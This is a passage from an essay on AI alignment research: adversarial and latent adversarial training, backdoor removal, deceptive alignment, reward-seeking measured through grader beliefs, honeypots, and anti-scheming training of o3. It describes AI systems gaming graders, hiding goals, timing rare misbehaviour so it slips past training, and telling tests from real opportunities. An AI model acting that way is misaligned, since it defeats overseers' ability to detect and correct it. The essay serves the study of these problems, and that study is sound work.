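| Dates from 2030 or later | 30% | 1 in a million | 0.0000003 |
| Would make the system want to kill everyone | 1 in a trillion | 100% | 0.000000000001 |

The adversary submits the first description. Its product of 0.0000009 amounts to about 900 failures over a billion uses. If training lowers the 90% to 0.01%, the expected number falls to 0.1, and the adversary turns to the second description, which still accounts for about 300. The third is too improbable to matter, so it no longer needs a special rule to exclude it.

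The largest product can understate the total risk. If no input fitted both of the first two descriptions, the probability of failure would be at least 0.0000012, which is more than either product alone. The adversary can fix this by submitting a single description that means "either of these". The product equals the total risk when the description covers every input on which the system would misbehave.

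In the extreme case, the adversary could submit the description "an input on which this system behaves unacceptably". The probability of unacceptable behavior given that description is then 1, and the probability of encountering such an input is what developers wanted to know in the first place. Hubinger allows such a description, but it leaves all the work to the overseer. Relaxing the adversary's task has shifted the difficulty to estimating these two probabilities.

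### What the overseer has to know

The overseer can't test the system on the factors of RSA-2048, so the 90% in the table has to come from understanding how the system works internally.

Hubinger imagines the overseer as a person who can consult copies of the system, an arrangement called amplification. Together, the person and the copies should know more than a single copy does. But an unsafe system would then be helping to judge itself, so he proposes using an older copy that developers already trust, and checking the new one before it has changed enough to deceive the old one. Suppose the new copy would reach that point after 1,000 training steps. If a check at step 999 finds unacceptable behaviour, the developers can use binary search on the saved versions to find where it began in about ten checks, then retrain from just before it.

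Even with a trustworthy overseer, four conditions have to hold for a chosen level of risk ε:

1. If the overseer believes that the risk of unacceptable behaviour in use is below ε, it really is.
2. If the risk is above ε, some description would convince the overseer of this.
3. The adversary can find such a description without too much difficulty.
4. Training can find a capable system that is safe and that the overseer can confidently recognise as safe.

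The first condition requires a good forecast of what the system will encounter in deployment. The overseer can be quite unsure whether any particular description will come true, as long as it can rule out enough to bring the total below ε. But a system with a good forecast of deployment can also better predict how deployment differs from training, and could use this to choose when to misbehave.

Hubinger argues that an overseer may be able to estimate a system's behaviour under conditions that nobody can stage. The overseer can ignore any condition that the system has no way to check, because that condition can't affect what the system does. The remaining conditions must be represented somewhere in the system, and an overseer built from copies of the system should have access to them.

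The second and third conditions are easier to meet if the overseer is suspicious by default. It can then treat any part of a system it doesn't understand as potentially unsafe, without having to prove that the system is dangerous. But this suspicion makes the fourth condition harder to meet, because even a perfectly safe system fails if nobody understands it well enough to tell that it is safe. If systems that can be understood are much less capable than those that can't, developers will be tempted to build the latter. Hubinger considers the fourth condition the most critical.

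Tools for reading networks would therefore have to reveal information a system holds but doesn't express in its output, which conditions most affect its decisions, and how it would act in situations that nobody can construct. If the system searches among plans, they would also have to reveal the goal of that search. Developers could inspect finished networks, reward networks during training for being easier to read, or design them to be readable from the start. He expects to need some combination of these.

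### Whether reading the internals can be enough

Christiano argues that malign failures should be visible inside a network because they take skill, which a network acquires only through training. The part of the network that would carry out a competent harmful plan must therefore already be active on the training data. Inspectors could study that part on ordinary inputs, without imagining every situation in which it might cause harm.

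He illustrates this with aliens who breed humans to solve mathematical problems. The humans solve every problem, so behavioural tests reveal nothing wrong. An alien who could read their thoughts might discover that they cooperate only because they expect to die otherwise, and that they would behave very differently if they saw a chance to escape.

Rohin Shah, one of the goal misgeneralisation researchers, agreed that such techniques would remove some failures but doubted that they could provide guarantees. An adversary would have to find every way that a system could fail, because a single missed failure could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Extra information might let the adversary find them all, but developers would have trouble knowing that it had. He thought that reading a network's internals also adds safety without guaranteeing it, since nobody can be sure that the tools reveal every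 failure in a form people understand.

Shah was also somewhat sceptical of dividing a network into a model of the world, a search procedure and an objective, as one of Hubinger's proposals requires. If the division worked, the overseer could check the objective directly. Shah guessed that many forms of intelligent thought don't separate neatly into these parts. He thought the division was useful for building understanding but was more worried about it as an actual plan.

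Another reader objected that a system trained to satisfy the overseer might learn only to look acceptable, which would make its bad behaviour harder to detect. Hubinger replied that the overseer's check only has to work until the system can deceive the overseer. Before then, he said, the danger is ordinary overfitting to an imperfect signal. He thinks this is solvable, particularly if the check enforces an easily verified property that rules out deception.

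Christiano shares some of the reader's concern that if developers use their tools to find failures and train them away many times, they may remove the failures those tools can reveal and leave the rest. He would treat finding even one potential catastrophe as a near miss and a reason to seriously rework the project, unless developers had very good reason to trust their tools.

Shah's objection seems right about guarantees, at least for now. The four conditions are more useful as a description of what interpretability research (the study of networks' internal workings) would have to achieve than as a procedure for developers. But a method can be worth using even if it misses some failures, and one simplified version of the idea is already practical.

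### Altering activations instead of inputs

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations, which the next layer uses. In latent adversarial training, the adversary changes some of these numbers directly. A single round works as follows:

1. The computer feeds an ordinary input to the network and runs it as far as a chosen layer.
2. The adversary changes the activations at that layer, within a stated limit, in whatever direction makes bad output more likely. It can use the same gradient method that finds the worst pixel changes.
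3. The remaining layers compute an output from the altered activations.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the parameters so that the output is good despite the change.

Developers usually mix in ordinary training so that the network keeps its abilities. If h(x, w) stands for the activations at the chosen layer and g for the rest of the network, the objective is

min_w E [ max_‖δ‖≤ε L( y, g( h(x, w) + δ, w ) ) ]

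This is the same min-max problem as for images, except that the adversary adds δ to the activations instead of the pixels.

A toy version of Christiano's example shows why this might help. Suppose one activation, s, is 1 when the input contains the factors of RSA-2048 and 0 otherwise. The network computes a score, 8s − 4, and behaves badly with probability 1/(1 + e^−score). This probability is about 2% when s is 0 and 98% when s is 1.

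Ordinary adversarial training can't correct the weight of 8. Its effect on the score is proportional to s, and s is 0 for every input the adversary can write, so changing the weight has no effect on the training loss. In latent adversarial training, the adversary adds 1 to s directly, without factoring anything. The network then misbehaves 98% of the time, which produces a strong gradient towards a smaller weight. If the weight falls to 2, the real trigger would cause bad behaviour only about 12% of the time.

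The adversary needs limits, as Christiano had already warned. If developers want a language model never to write a certain word, an adversary with access to the last layer can always make the model write it, and the model learns nothing useful. Developers can keep the adversary away from the last few layers, let it change only a small share of the activations, and cap the size of each change. They could begin with tight limits and loosen them as the model improves. If the adversary still wins every time no matter how long training continues, the limits are probably too loose.

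### Experiments on backdoors and jailbreaks

Casper, Schulze and colleagues tested the method in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024). They planted backdoors in networks and then tried to remove them without using the triggers. They also tested the networks against kinds of attack left out of training. In image classification, text classification and text generation, training with altered activations usually led to better resistance to the new attacks and better performance on ordinary data than training with altered inputs.

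Their adversary was optimised only to worsen the network's performance. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues used a more targeted one in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024). For each harmful request, the adversary altered a language model's activations to make a particular harmful answer more likely, and the model was trained to refuse anyway. This protected against jailbreaks better than R2D2, a strong defence that trains on adversarial text, and used orders of magnitude less computation. The lower computation makes sense because a search for adversarial text has to try discrete combinations of words, whereas activations can be adjusted smoothly along the gradient.

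The same team used the method to weaken backdoors in language models without knowing the triggers, and it worked better than the same training without altered activations. This is direct evidence that an adversary can help remove a backdoor's behaviour without producing its trigger. But researchers had planted these backdoors by ordinary fine-tuning, without trying to hide them inside the network, so a cryptographic backdoor would be a much harder test.

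*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025), by Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, examined what the method changes inside Llama 2 7B, a small language model. It compared the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. After latent adversarial training, two directions accounted for about 75% of the variation in the difference, considerably more than in models with other safety training. An attacker with access to the model can try to disable refusals by erasing such a direction. Latent adversarial training made the model more resistant to this attack when the direction came from another model, but less resistant when it came from the trained model itself. This resembles the Go experiments, where defences held against old attackers but failed against new ones.

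A second concern is that models learn to refuse too much. To address this, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models against jailbreak attacks*, restrict the adversary to the parts of the activations that best separate harmful from harmless requests, and correct for excessive refusals when the model is in use. The need for a correction suggests that a model trained against altered activations can have trouble telling a disguised harmful request from a harmless one.

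### Altered activations that cover too little or match no input

Because the adversary's changes are limited, training against it can leave the real failure in place. In the toy example, suppose the adversary may add only 0.3 to s, so the network misbehaves about 17% of the time under attack. Training might reduce the 8 to 5 and the rate under attack to about 8%, and developers could reasonably conclude that it had worked. But the real trigger sets s to 1, and the network would then misbehave about 73% of the time.

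Real networks are also unlikely to store a trigger in a single number. The check for RSA-2048 could be spread across many layers, or so mixed with other computations that no small change to the activations would have the same effect. It is hard in general to tell whether two circuits compute the same thing, and the backdoor theorems show that in some cases even full access to the parameters doesn't help. An adversary that alters activations may therefore fail to find a change that produces the bad behaviour if the backdoor is well hidden.

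One reader of the original proposal worried that this kind of training would push networks to scramble their internals to resist it. Another replied that a system could do this deliberately only if it could know and control its own activations, which would be difficult. That is a fair answer about deliberate concealment, but concealment could also arise without intent. Gradient descent favours any parameters that withstand the alterations, and these could include parameters that keep the backdoor where the adversary doesn't reach.

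Conversely, the adversary may create internal states that no input could produce. It might switch on the activity for "these are the factors of RSA-2048" while the rest of the network represents a question about cooking. Training the network to behave well in impossible states uses up capacity and may damage useful abilities. For example, a safe system may need to predict what a dangerous opponent would do. If the adversary redirected this prediction into the system's own choice of action, the system would look dangerous, and training might weaken its ability to predict.

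Results from such attacks are therefore hard to interpret. A network that misbehaves when its activations are altered might never do so on a real input. It might also behave well under every permitted alteration and still fail on a real input that changes its activations more.

One remedy is to allow only activations that real inputs produce, or something close to them, which developers can estimate by running the network on a large collection of text. But the state that Christiano's example depends on, with s equal to 1, never occurs in such text because nobody has the factors to put there, so a limit that excludes every unfamiliar state would exclude that one too. To choose a better limit, developers would have to know which unfamiliar states a future input could cause, which requires the same understanding of the network's internals that relaxed adversarial training requires of its overseer.

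## Why a strategic system may pass every training test

A trigger that an adversary can't produce is especially dangerous if the system chooses it. A strategic system models its own training and testing, and chooses its behaviour partly to influence them. It could pursue an unintended goal and still respond well to every example an adversary constructs, so there would be no bad behaviour for training to correct.

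### What training leaves open

Ordinary training scores what a system does, not why it does it. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, examined what this means for a system that searches for plans to serve an objective of its own. In slightly different symbols, they wrote

w* = argmax_w E[ R(π_w) ], where π_w = argmax_π E[ U_w(π) ]

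Here w stands for the network's parameters, π_w for its policy and R for the reward. U_w is the system's own objective, and the simplifying assumption is that the system finds the best policy for it. Training favours parameters whose policy earns a high reward. It never scores U_w directly, so two systems with different objectives get the same score if they act alike.

Their example is a lamp that lights ten seconds after the system presses a button, with a reward whenever the lamp lights. A system that maximises button presses and one that maximises lamplight will both press the button as often as they can. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp, so the data contain enough information to tell the two goals apart, but selecting systems by their behaviour doesn't use that information.

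An adversary can separate the goal of lighting the lamp from the goal of pressing the button by disconnecting the button and providing another way to light the lamp. A system that maximises presses will keep pressing and lose reward, and training will change it. But if the system understands that training will change it when the lamp stays dark, it can light the lamp now in order to press buttons later. No arrangement of lamps and buttons will expose it as long as it can work out what earns reward.

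Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment. The argument for it has three premises:

1. The system has a goal that reaches beyond the current episode (one run of a task), so what happens after later updates matters to that goal.
2. It knows that it is in training and roughly what the training rewards.
3. It expects good behaviour now to protect the goal until it can pursue it freely, perhaps because training has ended.

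If all three hold, behaving well in training is a good plan for almost any long-term goal, harmless or not. In an interview with AXRP, Hubinger said the problem becomes particularly serious once developers have done adversarial training well, because by then they have removed the simple proxies. He doesn't think continuing to train a system while it is in use solves the problem. Each new input still tests how the system generalises, and some actions have results that later training can't undo.

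### Humans bred to do mathematics

In Christiano's thought experiment, aliens breed humans to solve mathematical problems. These humans satisfy all three premises because they care about more than the next problem, know what the aliens want, and expect to die if they refuse. Christiano called the example exotic and somewhat implausible, but he thought the same dynamic was likely in messier practical cases.

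Suppose that of every 100 humans at the start, 90 have a crude motive, such as a liking for easy puzzles, nine enjoy mathematics for its own sake, and one solves problems only to stay alive. The aliens set dull problems and very long ones, and breed only from people who solve them all, which removes the 90. The share who solve problems only to stay alive rises from 1% to 10%, although the tests gave them no advantage over the people who enjoy mathematics.

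Now suppose the aliens' answer key contains errors. In each generation, 5% of the people who enjoy mathematics fail because they give a correct answer where the key has a wrong one. The people who want to stay alive guess the key's answers and always pass. They start out outnumbered nine to one, but after 43 generations they are the majority.

Gradient descent adjusts one network instead of choosing among many individuals, so these numbers don't measure how often a strategic system would arise. They do show that harder tests can remove every crude motive while leaving a strategic one in place, and that scoring mistakes can favour the strategic motive.

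### Why varied training may favour seeking reward

A reward-seeking model forms beliefs about what its grader rewards and acts on them, much as people do when they guess the answer key. The grader is whatever scores the model's outputs, such as a program or another model. Varied training may make reward-seeking more common, because working out what the grader rewards is useful in every kind of task.

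In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues introduced a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and tested it on several training set-ups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

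A simplified example shows why a strategic system may pass every training test. Suppose a model has a different trick for each kind of task, plus the general strategy of working out what the grader wants. Each of these options has a weight, and the model uses it in proportion to that weight. An option's weight doubles with every 100 episodes on tasks where it works. Training lasts 1,000 episodes, split equally among the kinds of task.

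| Kinds of task | Growth in each trick's weight | Growth in the general strategy's weight | Head start the general strategy can overcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 times | 1,024 times | none |
| 2 | 32 times | 1,024 times | 32 times |
| 5 | 4 times | 1,024 times | 256 times |
| 10 | 2 times | 1,024 times | 512 times |

When a system trains on only one kind of task, a trick that starts out 100 times as likely as the general strategy stays 100 times as likely. Spreading the same total amount of training over ten kinds of task makes the general strategy more likely than the trick.

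*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with another toy model. Even if reward-seeking starts out less likely, enough extra variety still lets it dominate by the end of training. The boundary where it begins to dominate is roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability requires multiplying the variety by a roughly constant factor.

Adversarial training uses varied tasks to remove proxies, but reward-seeking works across tasks and so can survive it. Variety alone doesn't favor reward-seeking over the intended goal, such as helping the user honestly, because that goal also works across tasks. Reward-seeking gains its advantage on tasks where the grader is wrong. An adversary that looks for low scores will tend to find those tasks, since an honest system scores badly on them. Training on them then rewards the system for following the grader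 instead of the intended goal.

### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

A model that seeks reward and a model with the intended goal behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research changed what models believed about the grader (*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, 2026).

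They made two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents that resembled news articles, textbooks and academic papers. In one copy's documents, graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python), while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies coding tasks that didn't mention either preference. They defined the grader gap as

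grader gap = rate(grader wants f, developer wants the opposite) − rate(grader wants the opposite, developer wants f)

where each rate is how often the copy's code has feature f, relative to the opposite feature. If the first copy uses list comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 20%, the gap is 60 percentage points. A model that follows the developer has a negative gap, and one that ignores both has a gap of zero. Using two opposed authorities helps to rule out the possibility that the documents simply make list comprehensions come to mind more easily.

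The researchers ran this test on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run, without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow over the run. The researchers also set users, developers and a fictional European regulation against one another, and those gaps stayed small.

The pattern extended to honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. In another, it faced negative consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports. The early version's honesty depended little on which behaviour it believed the grader rewarded, but the late version's depended on it heavily. A model may therefore score well on honesty only because it thinks the grader rewards honesty.

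Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models with known dispositions. One was a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in scoring. Its gap on list comprehensions was 86 points, against 33 for the unmodified model. Højmark and colleagues also trained three models, one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trying to please.

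Reward-seeking doesn't seem to follow automatically from reinforcement learning. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the o3 experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. o3 and Olmo 3 differ in too many ways to say why. The o3 result is good evidence about one training run, and developers would have to test other runs separately.

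### Seeking reward and guarding a goal

A model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, or it might seek approval to stop training from changing some other goal. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking, and their measurement doesn't distinguish them. Only the second is deceptive alignment. The difference should appear in situations like these:

| Situation | System with the intended goal | System that values reward itself | System guarding a long-term goal |
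|---|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards a wrong answer | Gives the right answer | Gives the wrong answer | Gives the wrong answer if a low score would threaten its goal |
| The grader asks about the system's goals | Answers honestly | Gives whatever answer scores best | Hides its goal |
| The system is sure that nobody will score or correct it | Behaves as before | Hard to predict, since there is no reward to seek | Pursues its own goal |

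The first two rows can look the same for both kinds of reward-seeker, and developers can't easily stage the third without the system suspecting a test. Reading the model's reasoning may not reveal which kind it is either. In one of the o3 evaluations, the user asked for a random odd number, but apparently stray data showed that a grader would reward even ones. A late version reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. We can tell from this reasoning that the grader mattered, but not why.

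Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives a reason to expect the simpler kind. Both kinds have one goal that applies in every context, which training might favour. But a system that guards a long-term goal must also check whether seeking reward is still the best plan. In training it always is, so the check never changes what the system does, and it may fade or never develop.

A model that values only reward in the current episode is less likely to plan against its developers over months, but it isn't safe, because its good behaviour depends on the grader being right and the model believing the grader is there. Højmark and colleagues also warn that training against its misbehaviour may change its beliefs about what earns reward but not its preferences.

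### Models that reason about their own training

To guard a goal, a system must consider how its present actions will affect later training. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, found reasoning of this kind in GLM-5.3, a language model from the Chinese company Z.ai. They found it while reading transcripts of standard behavioural tests and had not tried to elicit it. The tasks mentioned neither training nor future models. The model sometimes reasoned that a misaligned action could become training data and make similar actions more likely later. At other times it considered what kind of agent it wanted to be in future situations and factored this into its choice.

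In these examples, GLM-5.3 appeared to protect goals that it believed its developers shared, but the researchers warn that similar reasoning could preserve misaligned goals. Their best guess is that this behavior grew out of reward-seeking and elaborate reasoning about oversight during reinforcement learning. If so, a model that habitually considers what the grader will reward can begin to consider what the next update will do.

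In the transcripts, GLM-5.3 reasoned that its present actions could shape later behaviour, although no prompt mentioned training. This is the central step of the argument from deceptive alignment, and it was still hypothetical in 2019. The transcripts don't show the model hiding a harmful goal.

### How well the premises hold

The premise that the system knows it is being trained now has the best support of the three. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity and detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. OpenAI says that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

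A system may know about training in general but be unable to tell whether a particular episode is part of it. It could then misbehave at random and hope to do so after training. Hubinger worked out the best rate for a system that wants to misbehave at least once in use and never in training. If it behaves well with probability p at each of n training steps and m later uses, its chance of success is

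pⁿ(1 − pᵐ)

Suppose a system behaves well with independent probability p at each of m training steps and n uses. Its chance of passing training and then misbehaving at least once in use is pᵐ(1 − pⁿ). This is highest when pⁿ = m/(m + n), which makes the chance of misbehaviour in use n/(m + n). With a million training steps and a billion uses, the system should misbehave about once in 145 million steps. It would then get through training undetected 99.3% of the time and almost certainly misbehave in use. Varying the inputs wouldn't help an adversary, because the misbehaviour doesn't depend on them. The plan does require very precise control over a tiny probability, and a system with no long-term goal would have no reason to attempt it.

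Whether such long-term goals form is much less certain. Training rewards results within an episode, so a goal that extends beyond it has no direct advantage. Hubinger told AXRP that he had no idea how often trained networks search internally for plans to serve an objective, and guessed that most systems at the time didn't. He thought that even OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 at a professional level, was probably mostly a collection of rules of thumb. Today's models often write out plans before they act, so there is less reason to doubt that they plan, but a model can plan how to finish a task without having any goal beyond it.

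Early training might also establish the intended goal before the system can act strategically. OpenAI mixed a small amount of data on beneficial traits, such as concern for human welfare, into a broader training run. The resulting model scored better on dozens of separate evaluations, including tests of deception and of exploiting flaws in scoring. This suggests that good behaviour can generalise well beyond the examples that teach it. The result is weaker evidence about the model's goals, because a model that had become better at guessing what evaluators want would also score better.

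Hubinger and colleagues argue that training will probably produce competent pursuit of a proxy before it produces the intended goal. To pursue a proxy, a system has to predict how its actions affect the proxy. To pursue the intended goal, it may also have to predict how the proxy affects that goal, an ability that is useful only once the first is in place. Gradient descent improves one part at a time, given the state of the others, so it favors the proxy first. If the system comes to understand its training before it acquires the intended goal, it may start to protect the proxy. The maze agents described above, which kept earlier preferences through a second stage of training, show that early goals can persist even in systems that do not act strategically.

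Holding a hidden goal may also require extra computation. To explain why evolution gave us simple desires, Hubinger and colleagues imagine a child who cares only about spreading its genes. To avoid stubbing its toe, the child would have to work out that an injury slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. A deceptive system that derives every helpful action from a distant goal must do similar reasoning, and it could lose to a system that simply likes doing the task. The deceptive system could reduce this reasoning by deciding once to do what the grader wants and then following that rule. Hubinger suggested on the AXRP podcast that people work in much this way, planning occasionally and acting on habits in between.

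A habit of this kind could gradually replace the plan behind it, which casts doubt on the third premise. Many reinforcement-learning methods compare each reply's reward with the average for replies to the same task, then strengthen whatever led to the better ones. A system that always earned the highest reward would receive almost no updates, so its goal would be safe from change, but a system whose rewards still vary keeps changing even if all its behaviour looks good. Reward does not reinforce reasoning that never affects the outcome, and common training techniques shrink unused parameters slightly at every step. At 0.01% a step, less than 1% of such a parameter would remain after 50,000 steps.

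This erosion is not guaranteed, because a system might guard its goal with the general planning skills it uses on every task, which training would maintain. The goal may still drift in ways the system didn't expect. Suppose a system values honesty but gives a false answer that the grader expects, hoping that a high score will keep training from changing it. The reward then strengthens the habit of giving expected answers over true ones. Scoring well in training is therefore an unreliable way for a system to protect its goal. A system might try it anyway, and the goal it ends up with may not be the one its developers intended.

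Hubinger argues that an overseer's check has to work only until the system can deceive the overseer, and the same applies to adversarial training. Until then, a system with the wrong goal will pursue it openly when it gets the chance, and an adversary can find such opportunities for use in training. On the AXRP podcast, he described a system that would gain by deceiving its developers but hasn't yet realised it. Developers who catch the wrong goal at that stage don't have to outwit a system that is trying to deceive them.

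How long that stage lasts depends on the order in which abilities and goals develop. An agent that starts with no knowledge of the world has to discover that it is in training. A language model is trained on a lot of text about how developers train AI before reinforcement learning begins, so it may understand training before it has any stable goal to protect. That could make the safe period very short. To use that period, developers have to test throughout training. In the o3 run, beliefs about the grader had little effect on honesty at the early stage and a large effect at the late one, so developers would have had to test between those stages to intervene before the change.

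## Whether training on caught misconduct removes it or hides it

When developers catch a system misbehaving, they can train it to act differently. Some misconduct appears only when it seems likely to go unnoticed, so developers may set up a honeypot, a constructed situation in which misconduct seems safe. For example, an AI agent that maintains a company's computers might find an administrator's password and a way to switch off the activity log. If the agent uses them, the developers train it on the correct behaviour in that situation. Once the agent stops misbehaving in the honeypot, they still need to find out whether the training removed the misconduct or hid it.

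### Three explanations for a clean record

Training on honeypots can make a system less inclined to misbehave in any situation. It can also leave that inclination unchanged but make the system treat any opportunity to misbehave as a possible test. Or it can make the system better at distinguishing tests from real opportunities, so that it misbehaves only in the real ones.

To compare these effects, suppose a system estimates the chance that an opportunity is real and misbehaves if the estimate exceeds a threshold. With invented numbers, training could change it in these ways:

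| | Threshold | Estimate at a honeypot | Estimate at a real opportunity | Misbehaves at a honeypot | Misbehaves at a real opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 70% | 80% | yes | yes |
| Less inclination | 95% | 70% | 80% | no | no |
| More suspicion | 60% | 35% | 40% | no | no |
| Better discrimination | 60% | 30% | 90% | no | yes |

Developers who observe only the honeypots get the same clean record from all three effects.

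A system that suspects opportunities to misbehave are tests is safer, but less reliably so than one that is no longer inclined to misbehave. Strong evidence that an opportunity is real might remove the suspicion. A suspicious system could also keep an unwanted goal and pursue it in ways that honeypots seldom test, such as deliberately doing mediocre work on safety research.

A system can get better at telling honeypots from real opportunities to misbehave without planning to deceive anyone. If every honeypot contains a conveniently placed password, the system may learn to behave well only around conveniently placed passwords. This is ordinary overfitting, as when KataGo learned to handle some rings of stones and not others. A strategic system could reach the same result by working out what kinds of honeypot its developers can build.

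### Why the examples run out

As training on honeypots reduces misconduct in them, it leaves fewer examples for the next round. Suppose developers have 1,000 honeypots, and a system misbehaves in 20% of them and in 50% of real opportunities. Each round of training cuts the rate in honeypots to a tenth but only halves the rate in real opportunities. The first round has 200 examples of misconduct to train on, the second has 20 and the third has two. After the third round, the expected number is 0.2, so the developers will probably find none. The system still misbehaves in about 6% of real opportunities.

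More convincing honeypots would supply new examples. But they are harder to build, and the earlier rounds of training may have taught the system which signs of a honeypot to look for.

The examples can also be hard to learn from. An agent's misconduct may stretch over hundreds of actions, and developers have to show the agent a better sequence. If they write one themselves, the agent may recognise that the actions aren't its own, and what it learns may not carry over to actions it chooses itself. If they reward only good sequences that the agent produces, they have to wait for it to produce some.

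### A model that hid its politics

Researchers have tested these effects on a small scale with Gemma 3 4B, a Google language model with four billion parameters. They gave it private instructions to hide conservative views from its developer and reveal them only to users who were certainly conservative. They then trained it on 300 two-choice political questions from users who had described themselves. After training, it gave liberal users the liberal answer with an average probability of 99.8% and conservative users the conservative answer with an average of 99.6%.

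In this experiment, a conservative answer represents misconduct, and a clearly conservative user represents a safe opportunity for it. The researchers trained the model to give liberal answers to some conservative users, then tested it on clearly conservative users it hadn't seen.

The first broad training set contained 16 randomly chosen, clearly conservative users. After 20 passes through it, the model gave the intended liberal answer to about 76% of the users it had not been trained on, up from almost none. With 800 such examples, it behaved as intended.

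Real honeypots probably resemble only some of the situations in which a system would misbehave, so the researchers also tried training on a narrow set of users. These users mentioned that they liked guns, but many, such as professors and wildlife researchers, could easily have been liberals. Training on 16 of them produced the intended answer for 85% of the clearly conservative users, and training on 800 raised this to 99%.

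If the model had mainly learned to discriminate, it would have given liberal answers to ambiguous gun owners and kept giving conservative answers to obviously conservative users. The high scores on the obvious cases are evidence against this.

To separate suspicion from a loss of inclination, the researchers had the model complete a sentence about the user's political leaning and compared the probabilities it assigned to "liberal" and "conservative". After training on the narrow set, the model described most of the clearly conservative users as liberal. This resembles an agent deciding that its opportunities are not real, and it may account for most of the improvement. The inclination probably fell too, because the model began giving liberal answers slightly before it changed its descriptions, and even at the end it gave liberal answers to some users it still described as conservative. The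 sentence-completion test is fragile, though, and may not capture what the model relies on when choosing an answer.

Training without honeypots also helped, depending on the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters. Here the researchers used only 2,400 clearly liberal users, to whom the model already gave the intended answers:

| Learning rate | Fall in conservative answers to conservative users (percentage points) | Same test with the political roles reversed |
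|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 88.5 in one run, 57.7 in another | 95.5 |
| 0.000003 | 19.8 | 43.0 |
| 0.000001 | 5.0 | not given |

The larger steps didn't noticeably damage the model's other abilities. Its score on a general knowledge exam rose slightly, from 53.6% to 54.8%, in the run with the 57.7-point fall. Large, noisy steps may remove the hidden behaviour by pushing the parameters out of the narrow region that supports it. A low learning rate also weakened training on the 16 gun owners, mainly because the model learned less from each example.

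This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from a very easy case. The model was small, had learned its habit from only 300 examples, and only had to choose between two answers. It had no reason to think about its own training. The researchers corrected it by showing it the right answers, whereas developers of advanced agents rely heavily on rewards. They also trained it on the corrective examples alone. Mixing in ordinary conversations, as developers normally would, might have let the model treat the two groups of users differently again.

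In 2024, researchers planted backdoors in language models and found that adversarial training could hide the backdoored behaviour instead of removing it. But later small-scale work has not found the same resistance to training.

### Training two models not to deceive

A larger experiment used OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which people were already using. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) and Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describe how the two organisations tried to train the models not to take covert actions, which means deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task.

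The training was only partly adversarial. Researchers built situations in which a model could finish its task only by secretly breaking a rule, and the original models often broke it. But the training taught a written specification rather than simply penalising each violation. Its main principle forbids covert actions and strategic deception. Other principles require the model to report violations and to assume, when in doubt, that an action is forbidden.

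Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn explained the procedure in the talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?*:

1. The researchers gave the model the specification and ran it in the training situations.
2. They kept the runs in which the model both reasoned from the specification and acted openly.
3. They trained the model to reproduce this reasoning and behaviour without seeing the specification.
4. They continued with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the model's actions. Rewarding its reasoning might have taught it to write reasoning that merely looked good.

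A model could pass all these situations by refusing every task, so the researchers added nearly identical situations that had an honest solution and trained the model to complete the task in those.

They then tested the models on 26 evaluations that different researchers had built separately. These covered types of misconduct absent from training, such as sabotage and deliberately poor performance on tests. The researchers also counted how often the models' written reasoning mentioned being tested:

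| | o3 before | o3 after | o4-mini before | o4-mini after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions | 13% | 0.4% | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Explicit mentions of being tested | 2.3% | 4.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

The covert-action rates are conservative because people read the reasoning behind every suspected case and counted only the unambiguous ones. Hobbhahn thinks looser criteria might double all four rates.

A thirtyfold reduction on unfamiliar tests is impressive, but a model could achieve it without becoming more honest in real use. It may have learned not to deceive people, or it may have learned to be honest whenever it seems to be in a test of honesty.

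The researchers edited o3's reasoning to check whether evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is or may be in a test, affects its behaviour. When they removed o3's thoughts about being tested and let it continue, covert actions rose from 13% to 24%. When they inserted such thoughts into reasoning that had none, covert actions fell from 24% to 18%. Evaluation awareness therefore caused some of o3's good behaviour.

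The awareness that o3 expressed can't account for most of the improvement. Even if every response that mentioned a test would otherwise have been covert, the trained o3 would have had a rate of at most 4.9% (0.4% plus 4.5%), far below the 13% before training. The same calculation for o4-mini gives 5.8%, compared with 8.7% before training.

These limits don't cover awareness that a model never mentions, which may be much more common. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that internal activity indicated awareness in 6.8% of conversation turns, while the model mentioned it in only 1.1%. If the ratio were similar in o3, awareness could in principle account for the whole reduction, though the two models and sets of tests are quite different.

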